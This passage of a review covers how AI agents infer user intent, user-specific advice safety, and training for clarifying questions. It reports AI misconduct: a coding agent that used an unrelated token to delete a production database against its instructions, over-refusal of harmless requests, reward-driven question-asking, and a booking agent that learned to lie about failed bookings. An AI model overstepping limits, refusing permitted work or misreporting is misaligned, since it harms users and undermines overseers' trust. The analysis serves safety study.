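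| Measure | Simple prompt | Three checks in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed misaligned records, mostly incomplete requests (148) | 44.3 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
| Missed misaligned records, office tasks (62) | 32.4 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Interrupted aligned records (34) | 10.9 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Interrupted successful office tasks (326) | 31.2 | 36.8 | 13.0 |

The first row is impressive, especially because small models did almost as well as large ones. A lot of the gain came from describing the checks, but separating them also reduced interruptions in the office tasks. The improvement was less consistent for strong models. On the office tasks, GPT-5 missed 7.4% of misaligned records with ProvenanceGuard and 2.3% with the simple prompt. ProvenanceGuard also cost more, about 1.1 cents per record compared with 0.3.

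The third row has the weakest evidence. She and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in needless interruptions, but they point out that 34 records are too few to rule one out. This uncertainty matters because the third check, read strictly, would make an agent stop whenever two options were reasonable. The laptop's owner would accept many ways of freeing up space, so the agent would stop constantly. The check also takes no account of how bad a wrong guess would be, so it treats a choice between two caches like a choice between two client folders.

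The result depends heavily on how the agent describes its plan. If the current step is "free up space", deleting old-projects is one option among many and the guard should block it. If the step is "delete old-projects", only one action fits. ProvenanceGuard takes the agent's plan as given, and She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can fit a plan that has already departed from what the user wants. In their tests, GPT-5 reconstructed the plans because the original records didn't contain any.

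### Two incidents

Two incidents from 2026, both described by the people affected, show why it is important to distinguish misreading an intention from breaking a limit or making a mistake in execution.

In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. This deleted both the live data and the volume's backups. Railway later restored the data.

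The agent seems to have understood the goal, which was to get the staging environment working, but it broke a stated limit. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. It also wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane published an explanation in which the agent admitted to guessing, but a model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. Asking Crane for permission to delete the volume would very likely have prevented the loss, because Crane would have refused. So would checking what the volume contained, or giving the agent a token that couldn't delete anything.

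In the other incident, in February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. By his account, the agent asked whether it could delete some temporary files, and he agreed. It then tried to rename a folder and deleted it by mistake, along with about 15 years of family photographs. He got them back from iCloud.

This appears to be an execution error. The agent had understood the job and asked permission for the deletion it planned. Another question would hardly have helped, because the agent didn't know it was about to delete the photographs, and Davidov would have had no reason to refuse a request to rename a folder. The remedy was a backup copy of the photographs. ProvenanceGuard might not have blocked the action either, since it checks whether a command fits the request, not whether it will do what the agent expects.

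Such stories reach the public because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how common these failures are. Records of real coding sessions are a better source for that.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including where a user has set no limits. The risks described in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include an assistant that deletes every file when a user tells it to clean up her desktop. OpenAI wants its models to assume that users have roughly the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. Liu and colleagues argue that a similar assumption causes models to misread users in long conversations. The assumption is much more reliable for limits than for tastes, because almost everybody wants to keep their photographs but people differ about tables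 and lists. If an agent is still unsure what the user wants, it should minimise the expected harm from mistakes that nobody can undo.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two rules for agents in September 2025. The first requires an agent to stay within a scope it shares with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including time and money spent), and when it must stop and ask. Before booking a business trip, for example, the agent might propose a $4,000 budget, a specific area for the hotel and a 24-hour deadline. It may not exceed the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask the user to widen it.

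An agreed scope rules out actions beyond it, even if the user never mentioned them. If the laptop's owner agrees that the agent may delete files in two named folders and nowhere else, she doesn't have to list the other files it must leave alone. But a narrow scope leads to more requests for approval, and OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything.

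The second rule covers side effects within the scope. The agent should choose actions that are easy to reverse and in proportion to the task. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the agent could offer to archive them instead, and show her a list of newsletters before unsubscribing her from any. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, but its summary of that update lists no change to either rule.

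Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. It divides what a user wants into immediate desires, final goals and unstated standards. An immediate desire is the result the user wants from this request, and Claude should read it neither too literally nor too liberally. A final goal is the user's reason for asking. Unstated standards are things the user expects but might not think to mention, such as code in the programming language they already use. For the laptop's owner, the immediate desire might be 12 gigabytes of free space and the final goal might be a successful update. One unstated standard is that her work is still there afterwards.

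Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants a model to treat its guess about a user's deeper goals as permission to act. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. OpenAI's models may advise a user about a dispute with a colleague but must never message the colleague on their own initiative. The main difference is that OpenAI relies more on an explicit agreement, and Anthropic more on the model's judgement. In the PocketOS case, a scope clearly limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had checked which environment the volume belonged to.

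These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It also describes the guidance on side effects as considerations to weigh against speed and effectiveness, so a violation can be hard to identify. Outsiders have limited evidence of how well models comply. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex covers actions that destroy data but doesn't clearly test whether the model keeps to an agreed scope.

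## Advice whose safety depends on who is asking

Even an agent that respects every limit on its actions can harm a user with advice. Suppose someone asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. Eating a little less, walking more and checking their weight regularly is sensible advice for most adults. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the person asking is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. The same advice could trigger a relapse, but nothing in her question reveals that risk.

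The reply did warn people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end, after detailed instructions. A language model rated the reply 5 out of 7 for safety when it had no information about the reader, but no more than 3 when it was given her profile.

User-specific safety is the safety of a reply for the particular person who will act on it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a reply as unsafe in this sense if it is harmless to the general population but puts a particular group at risk. A rating that ignores the reader is in effect a rating for an average reader. If a reply deserves 5 for 98% of readers and 2 for the rest, its average is 4.94, so it looks almost as safe as one that deserves 5 for everybody. The reward model in single-turn training has the same problem.

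Inferring what the user wants doesn't solve this problem. The girl may sincerely want to lose weight, so an agent could understand her intention perfectly and still harm what Gabriel calls her interests.

### Rating advice with and without the reader

Kempermann and colleagues chose four health topics, such as diet and stress, and four financial ones, such as debt and saving. For each topic, GPT-4o wrote questions based on Reddit posts, and the researchers kept six that contained no personal details. People with a postgraduate degree and experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile had 14 details, including age, income, debts, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several kinds of problem that made one another worse, such as poverty, illness and isolation.

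Three models answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), considering how likely and severe any harm would be and how good the warnings were. It rated the answers once without seeing a profile and again for each client. The table shows the average ratings.

| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
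|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the ratings fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". The models had no information about these clients and couldn't tailor their answers to them, so the ratings measure the risk of giving advice without first asking about the person's circumstances.

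Real users often include personal details in their prompts. The researchers therefore asked 100 regular users of language models per topic which of the 14 details they would be most likely to include. They also asked ten professionals which details matter most for safe advice. On average, the two groups' top five lists shared 4.5 details in health and 3.75 in finance. Results were similar whether details were added to the prompts in the users' order or the professionals'.

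With the professionals' top five details in the prompt, the gap for highly vulnerable users shrank from a little over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health, and from 1.7–1.9 to 0.7–0.9 in finance. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic disclosure is not enough. The result is clearer for health than for finance. The gap counts differences in either direction, and in finance it ended up about as large as the gap for people with low vulnerability, whose advice was safer than it looked. The experiment may also overstate what people reveal, since someone who says she would mention her health when asking about a diet may still leave out an eating disorder.

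The experiment is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. No doctors or financial advisers checked o3's ratings. Its instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability, which could explain about half of the two-point drop and all of the increases for people with low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues treat the similar pattern across models and topics as preliminary evidence that o3 is a reliable judge, but a biased judge could produce the same pattern.

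### Real health conversations in four countries

Invented clients can't show how often real people get advice that is unsafe for them. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete chat histories. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, and 15,555 of them were about health.

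Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the replies on the scale from *Safe for Whom?*, and each conversation took the score of its least safe reply. The researchers called a conversation high-risk if it scored 3 or less. Without information from the user's other conversations, between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

To recover the missing context, GPT-5-mini extracted lasting facts relevant to health from each user's earlier messages, such as chronic illnesses, habits, family situation and finances. The profile for each conversation included only what the user had revealed before it began. Gemini then rated the replies again with this profile. Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, had enough history, and they were riskier than average even before the profile was added.

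| Country | Conversations | High-risk without profile (%) | High-risk with profile (%) | Low-risk conversations that became high-risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3 | 44.4 | 25.2 |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1 | 42.7 | 26.0 |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3 | 51.8 | 26.1 |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5 | 51.1 | 26.3 |

In the other direction, between 5.6% and 9.9% of the conversations first rated high-risk became low-risk, usually because the profile showed that the danger didn't apply to that user. These percentages are of a smaller group than those in the last column. At the average rates for all four countries, about 182 of the 707 low-risk conversations in every 1,000 became high-risk, and about 26 of the 293 high-risk ones became low-risk.

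Fitness advice changed most. It was among the safest kinds of conversation without profiles, but its high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points with them. For example, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to a user in India who had undergone surgery on the small intestine. The rating fell from 6 to 1 because the exercises could cause a hernia or an internal tear. In Brazil, a user received ordinary advice on growing closer to a relative who, according to the profile, had abused the user in childhood.

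The profiles show what ChatGPT could have known, which may be more than it had when it answered. Some of these failures may therefore have happened because it didn't remember details about the user, and others because it didn't apply what it remembered. Newer models didn't solve the problem. Even without profiles, the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Newer models also handled later conversations, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from changes in how people used ChatGPT.

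As in *Safe for Whom?*, the judge could adjust its overall score by a point. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore checked the separate ratings for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards, which this rule doesn't affect. All three moved towards greater risk in every country, so the rule alone probably didn't cause the drop. But a model that has just summarised somebody's illnesses may rate any advice as riskier. Rating the same replies with someone else's profile would help measure that effect.

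One of the researchers also read 128 conversations that the judge had flagged without seeing the profiles, and found a specific problem in each. This supports the judge's basic ratings more than it supports the changes in ratings caused by the profiles. The participants were paid crowdworkers, and the study didn't measure health outcomes. Its figure of one in four describes a model's judgements about people who had already revealed a lot, so it can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users come to harm.

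### Asking before advising

An agent with no record of the user can ask for the missing facts, if the answer is worth the interruption. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RAISE, a system that chooses what to ask before it gives advice. The researchers first created PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive topics, half based on Reddit posts and half invented. One user, whose profile describes a 23-year-old with anxiety, asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Other profiles include details such as job, income, mental health and history of self-harm.

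Six models answered with and without these profiles. GPT-4o, which had the full profile in both cases, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well it fitted the user. The average rating rose from 2.8 without a profile to 4.0 with one.

RAISE tries to get most of this benefit with only a few questions:

1. Before it meets any users, it takes sample questions and searches for the best order in which to collect facts about the person asking. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences and concentrates on those that lead to better results. It stores the best sequence for each sample question.
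2. When a user asks for advice, it retrieves a stored sequence to decide which facts to ask about.
3. A separate module decides whether the system knows enough to answer safely. If not, RAISE holds back its advice and asks for another fact.

RAISE asked 2.7 questions on average and improved scores by 31.6%, compared with 43.2% for a complete profile. Planning the order in which to collect facts accounted for a small part of this gain, with scores 5.9% higher than for simpler ways of choosing facts. CAPE's careful choice of questions about taste also added little, so for both systems, having some relevant information mattered more than collecting it in the best order.

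GPT-4o, the judge in this study, is better tested than o3 was. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on 350 cases. However, it was also one of the six models it judged. Empathy and fit count for two-thirds of the total score, so a reply that sounds kinder and mentions the user's divorce can score higher even if it is no less dangerous. The 31.6% gain therefore doesn't mean that RAISE prevented 31.6% of harm.

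### When the model already knows

A model that has the relevant facts must also act on them. Early 2025 work by In and colleagues tested this with U-SafeBench, which covers 157 user profiles, each with a medical condition or a criminal record. Each prompt describes the user and then gives an instruction that would be harmless from most people. For example, a pregnant user asks a shopping agent for beer.

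The benchmark has 1,507 harmful instructions, which the model should refuse for the given user, and 429 that it should carry out because the user is a healthy adult with no criminal record. On average, 18 models refused only 18.6% of the harmful instructions, even though they were given the user's profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 63.8%, GPT-4o 31.9% and GPT-4o-mini 7.4%. The models refused 43.1% of harmful questions but only 9.9% of harmful requests to an agent, such as orders for products that could hurt the buyer. These models are old by late 2026, so the results are more useful as an early baseline than as a description of current systems.

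The researchers changed the prompt so that each model first listed what it should avoid with the user, then responded with that list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose to 83.5%, and it also carried out more of the harmless requests. The average safety score for the 15 general-purpose models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and some models got worse.

A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether each response was a refusal and agreed with human annotators in 92 of 100 cases. Recognizing a refusal is easier than judging medical risk, so the refusal counts are probably fairly accurate, but they don't show whether refusal was the best response. A reply that answered the question with a good warning would count as unsafe, which partly explains why these results look so much worse than the PENGUIN scores for models with a full profile.

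*PSG-Agent* (2025) puts a separate guardrail around the agent. One component builds a profile of the user from the current request and the chat history. Another estimates several kinds of harm, combines the estimates into a risk score from 0 to 100, and chooses one of four responses: allow, allow with safeguards, refuse but offer an alternative, or refuse. It also writes safety criteria for that user, which the system checks at several points while the agent works.

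These later checks matter when a harmless request leads to a risky action. If the girl recovering from anorexia asks for a week's groceries, the agent might add diet products because she talked about losing weight. A check before payment could catch them. The guardrail needs no changes to the underlying model, but it depends on an accurate profile. If she used her mother's account, the guardrail might apply her mother's criteria to her.

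### Privacy, patience and paternalism

The facts that make advice safer are often the ones people least want to share. RAISE may ask about income, mental health or self-harm, and PSG-Agent searches old conversations for such information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that profiles built to protect users could also be used for surveillance. They suggest storing the profiles locally, letting users control them, and having them expire.

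Questions also take time from people who don't need protection. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who ask about weight loss have had an eating disorder. If the agent asks all 1,000 about it, 980 answer a question that doesn't change the advice they get. If half of the 20 deny it, ten still get the ordinary diet plan. The agent could instead begin every answer with a warning and leave out targets for weight and calories. Most people would get a slightly less useful answer, but the ten who would have denied it would be safer.

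An agent that knows personal facts about a user can become overprotective. The benchmark by In and colleagues counts it as a failure if a model helps a user with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita. Many adults with depression would find a refusal insulting, and might stop telling the agent about their health. A person with a conviction for arson may want to start a fire quickly because he is camping. In the benchmark, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. An agent has more reason to step in when the user is 17, the danger is serious and specific, and she can't easily judge it herself.

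Personal information can also make an agent less careful. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how agents with stored memories of harmless everyday conversations responded to requests that a model should refuse whoever is asking. Depending on the model and the memory system, agents complied with 15.8% to 243.7% more of these requests than the same models without memory. The researchers argue that the memories make a harmful request seem to have an innocent purpose. An automatic detector, whose verdicts agreed closely with human ones, judged replies from agents with and without memory in the same way, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact rates.

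A developer could let a profile make the agent more cautious but never less. This would stop the agent from granting a dangerous request because of a stored hobby. But it would also keep the agent from being less cautious when a profile shows that a risk doesn't apply, as profiles did in up to a tenth of the high-risk conversations in the four-country study. Under a narrower rule, the agent would ignore the profile for requests that are dangerous from anyone, but the profile could make it more or less cautious when giving ordinary advice about diets, exercise and debt.

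## Training models on whole conversations

RAISE and PSG-Agent leave the language model unchanged and control it from outside. Developers can also train the model itself to ask good questions. The usual single-turn training discourages this because raters score each reply before seeing how it affects the rest of the conversation.

Suppose the laptop's owner asks an agent to plan albums for her photographs. Of the people who type this request, 60% want albums by date and 40% want albums by event. A plan that suits the user scores 10 points, and one that doesn't scores 2. A rater compares a complete plan for albums by date with the question "By date or by event?" The plan scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. The rater gives the question 3 because it contains no plan, so a model trained on such scores learns to guess instead of asking.

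If the conversation runs for one more turn, every user who was asked the question gets the right plan and loses 1 point for the effort of answering, which leaves 9. Of the users who were given the guess, 60% are satisfied. The others object and then get the right plan, but they lose 3 points for reading the wrong one and explaining what they wanted. The guess therefore scores an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, slightly less than the question. If 70% of users wanted albums by date, the guess would average 9.1 and the agent should make it. Scoring the outcome therefore favours the question only when it leads to a higher average score, whereas the rater of single replies prefers the guess in both cases.

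Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this kind of labelling is why models guess. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other asks about such choices first. The code was rated more helpful, but both replies scored zero on the task result, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and evaluated the result, the question scored far higher.

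### Labelling replies by simulated outcomes

Zhang, Knox and Choi look one exchange ahead. They use factual questions to which annotators gave several acceptable answers, and treat each answer as what a different user wants. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model drafts six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a second model writes the reply each user would give.
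3. A third model reads the exchange and gives each user a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. The direct answer gets the same kind of score, and it wins ties.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring candidate in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For example, suppose three people ask about football, and two of them mean soccer. A direct answer about soccer scores 2/3. Asking which game they mean scores 1 if the answers that follow are right. Asking which year they mean might still lead to soccer answers for everyone, which would also score 2/3, and the direct answer would win the tie.

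The table compares this method with alternatives on three small models. The F1 scores, out of 100, measure how well the final answers match the ones the users expected.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, by imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
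| The same, then simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, with simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulated outcomes beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which supports the argument about next-reply scores. But always asking a clarifying question also helped when the original question was unambiguous, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models in general. The gain could instead come from hints given by the simulated users, who knew the expected answer. The researchers removed only replies that contained it word for word.

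The last row shows that models learned what to ask better than they learned when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked a question 56% of the time. When the researchers had it ask equally often but at random, its score fell only from 24.3 to 23.4.

### STaR-GATE

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, look up to three exchanges ahead and replace the single right answer with one written for a particular person. GPT-4 reads a task, such as a request for interview advice, together with a description of the user, and writes an ideal response. The model in training gets only the task. The loop then runs as follows:

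1. For each pair of task and user, the model holds ten conversations with a simulated user.
2. The researchers measure how probable the ideal response is, according to the original model, after each conversation. They keep the conversation that makes it most probable.
3. The current model writes its own final response to that conversation.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the questions and the final response, but not on the user's replies. The new model then starts the next round.

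If a user wants a pasta recipe and the ideal response is a vegetarian recipe, asking about her diet makes that response more likely, while asking how many pans she owns probably doesn't.

After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's responses above the original's in 72% of comparisons. Step 3 was essential. With training on questions alone, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses taught it to state facts about users that had not come up in the conversation.

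Better questions explain only part of the 72%. When the original model wrote the responses from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons, and the advantage disappeared after the third round. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to use what the user had said. The ideal responses are also a questionable target. One advises an astrophysicist on a job interview and brings up her love of sailing and the mysterious letters she has been receiving. A model rewarded for making such text more likely may learn to over-personalise, a problem also found in agents with memory.

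### CollabLLM

CollabLLM applies the same idea to any kind of reply. It scores a reply m by what happens in the conversations that could follow it:

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(t, g)]

Here h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal, and t is a complete conversation that includes m and a simulated continuation. The average runs over possible continuations. Each conversation's reward is

R(t, g) = task result − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

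The task result might be whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term is a penalty of at most 1 for text the user has to read or write. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

For code, the penalty per token (λ) is 0.0005. Suppose the researchers simulate three continuations of a clarifying question, and two end with correct code. If the three average 800 tokens and an interactivity rating of 0.8, the question's reward is 0.67 − 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.07. If the model guesses instead, and one of three continuations ends with correct code, with averages of 1,200 tokens and a rating of 0.5, the guess's reward is 0.33 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.23.

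To create training data, the researchers generated several replies at each turn, simulated the next two turns three times for each reply, and ranked the replies. They continued the conversation with the best reply and used the ranking to form preference pairs for DPO. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on ready-made conversations of this kind, then on its own replies. The three tasks were writing a document similar to an existing article, solving programming problems and solving hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini played the user. The table shows results for the final version of CollabLLM. BLEU measures how closely the wording of a document matches the target article, and the last two rows are averages over the three tasks.

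| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics, correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity (0–100) | 37.3 | 47.2 | 68.0 |
| Tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,200 | 1,890 |

Wu and colleagues report 18.5% higher task performance, which is the average of three relative gains over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8 to 4 points, and the trained model still failed most of the code and mathematics problems. Interactivity improved much more, but the training rewarded it directly.

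A study with 201 people is better evidence. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% compared with the original model. It also reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model and by 15.6% compared with the prompted one, which some users found repetitive. Ratings of the original model fell as conversations went on, while CollabLLM's rose. But participants had to stay for at least eight turns, so the study can't show how CollabLLM affects people who would have been happy with the first draft. Some users also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

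### Which turn earned the result

CollabLLM simulates the future separately for each reply, which is expensive. Developers can instead let the model complete a conversation, score the result and train on everything it wrote. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, generates a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

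Training then makes every word of an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of four conversations about the laptop succeed, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each successful conversation gets an advantage of +1. If the agent asked five pointless questions in one of them and a sixth that revealed a missing backup, all six become more likely. Working out which turn deserves the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

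Rewarding each turn only for its immediate result can make training fail. For *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight training environments with simulated users, including travel booking, customer service and a game in which the agent guesses what the user is thinking of. In the guessing game, a question can rule out half the possibilities and still earn no points. Training collapsed when the researchers used only immediate rewards, because these were too sparse.

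It worked better to give every turn the same credit but count early progress for more in the score of the whole conversation:

R = Σ γ^(j−1) · r_j

Here r_j is the reward at turn j, and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.8, a point gained in turn 2 counts as 0.8 and one gained in turn 6 as 0.33. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this score averaged 0.565 across the environments, compared with 0.508 when the researchers just added up the rewards. GPT-4o averaged 0.445, and an untrained 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.313. Three of the eight environments weren't used in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still much better at the guessing game, scoring 0.90 compared with the trained model's 0.56.

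Qian and colleagues found that more complicated ways of dividing credit between turns made little difference. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a large benefit, probably because its method uses information about the task that Qian's rules do not. In its programming test, the agent gets a short description of a function and has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated colleague for details. The agent succeeds only if the final code passes ten hidden tests.

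SWEET-RL trains a second model, called a critic, to score each turn. The critic can read the reference solution, but the agent can't. It learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, in which one did better than the other:

P(first did better) = σ(β · [Σ A(turns of the first) − Σ A(turns of the second)])

A is the critic's score for a turn, and σ is the same function that converts score gaps into probabilities in a reward model. Only the total scores have to match the results, but a critic with access to the solution can identify which turns mattered. For example, if the reference code handles negative amounts differently, a question about them deserves credit. The agent then writes 16 candidate replies at each turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the agent to prefer replies from the top half. After training, the agent works without the critic or the solution.

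| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | Programming tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No training, no conversation | 6.9 |
| No training | 22.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |

The full method equalled GPT-4o's score. When the critic did not have the reference solution, the results were worse than with DPO on whole conversations. Zhou and colleagues also tried an ordinary language model as the judge of each turn, but it often judged replies by length and format instead of usefulness, even when it was given the solution. SWEET-RL also needs plenty of data, and with 3,000 training conversations it did worse than DPO. The larger restriction is that it needs a reference solution, which exists for a programming exercise but not for tasks on a real owner's laptop. In simulation, the hidden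 intent written for the user could serve the same purpose.

### Training with different kinds of user

An agent can complete a task and still annoy the user, so *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds two rewards to the one for the task. The first depends on the agent's questions. The agent gains 0.05 if they are all easy to answer, and loses 0.1 for each one the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would take the user some work, such as looking something up. The second depends on how the user prefers to interact. The agent gains 0.05 for following that preference and loses points for going against it. The researchers wrote 20 such preferences, including one for being asked questions only at the start, and kept eight out of training.

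The researchers used their method, PPP, to train a 36-billion-parameter model on vague requests. Each request was either to find the relevant functions in a code base or to research a question in a collection of web pages. The table gives scores out of 100 for the code task.

| Rewards used in training | Functions found (F1) | Low-effort conversations | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
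| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding only the task made the model less considerate, and each added reward improved mainly what it measured. Training raised the model's average score across both tasks and all three measures by 16.7 points. The model also learned to tell vague requests from precise ones. In the code task, it asked at least one question about every vague request, up from half before training, and still seldom asked about precise ones.

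*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that differences between users cause for the training algorithm. It uses 128 simulated users, four for each of 32 hidden preferences. One, a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin, wants someone to listen without giving advice. Others want practical advice at once.

GRPO takes each reward's difference from the group average and divides it by the spread of rewards in the group, which is unreliable when the group has few conversations. If four conversations with the student score 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61, the standard deviation is 0.005, and these trivial differences become advantages of −1 and +1. PB-GRPO still compares each conversation with the average for the same user and opening message, but it divides by the spread across all users who share that user's preference. If that spread is 0.1,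 the advantages shrink to ±0.05.

On 100 new users, the trained model satisfied the hidden preference in 63.8% of conversations, compared with 54.6% for ordinary GRPO and 38.5% for a method that calculates the spread across everyone. This evidence is preliminary, because the researchers ran each method only once and no person checked the scores. The preferences may also have been less than fully hidden, because the model could read a description of each user. The student's published background, for example, says she wants to talk about feeling worn down, not hear what she could do better.

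### What can go wrong

A model can learn to ask questions because asking earns reward. CollabLLM's interactivity judge is instructed to give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, so a question can raise the score even if the answer changes nothing. CollabLLM also penalizes length and scores the task result, which limits this but doesn't rule it out. In PPP, a version trained without the penalty for user effort asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer or had to research.

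One problem with an effort penalty is that developers have to choose its size. PPP subtracts 0.5 for a question that sends the user to look something up. If success is worth 1, such a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. That threshold seems too high when the agent is about to delete something permanently, and too low when it is choosing a file name.

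Models can also adapt to peculiarities of the simulated user. STaR-GATE's 72% fell to 65% and 62% when other language models played the user, although those models may have been worse at the role. In UserRL, training with GPT-4o as the user generally gave better results than training with a cheaper model, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests. Zhang and colleagues used different simulators for training and testing to avoid such overfitting. PB-GRPO is at greater risk of overfitting because Claude Sonnet 4 both played the users and judged the conversations. Overfitting can be harmful, as when the booking agent that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to lie about failed bookings.

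Tests with people reveal some of these mismatches. In a study of PPP, 33 people with programming experience worked through 300 sessions with three agents. They rated the trained model 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, and in 79% of cases people considered the number about right. But it also asked more questions that took real effort to answer than the other agents did, despite the penalty. Sun and colleagues think this is partly because the simulator's estimates of effort differed from what people experienced. Participants also criticised generic questions and an agent that got stuck in a loop when they didn't know a detail.

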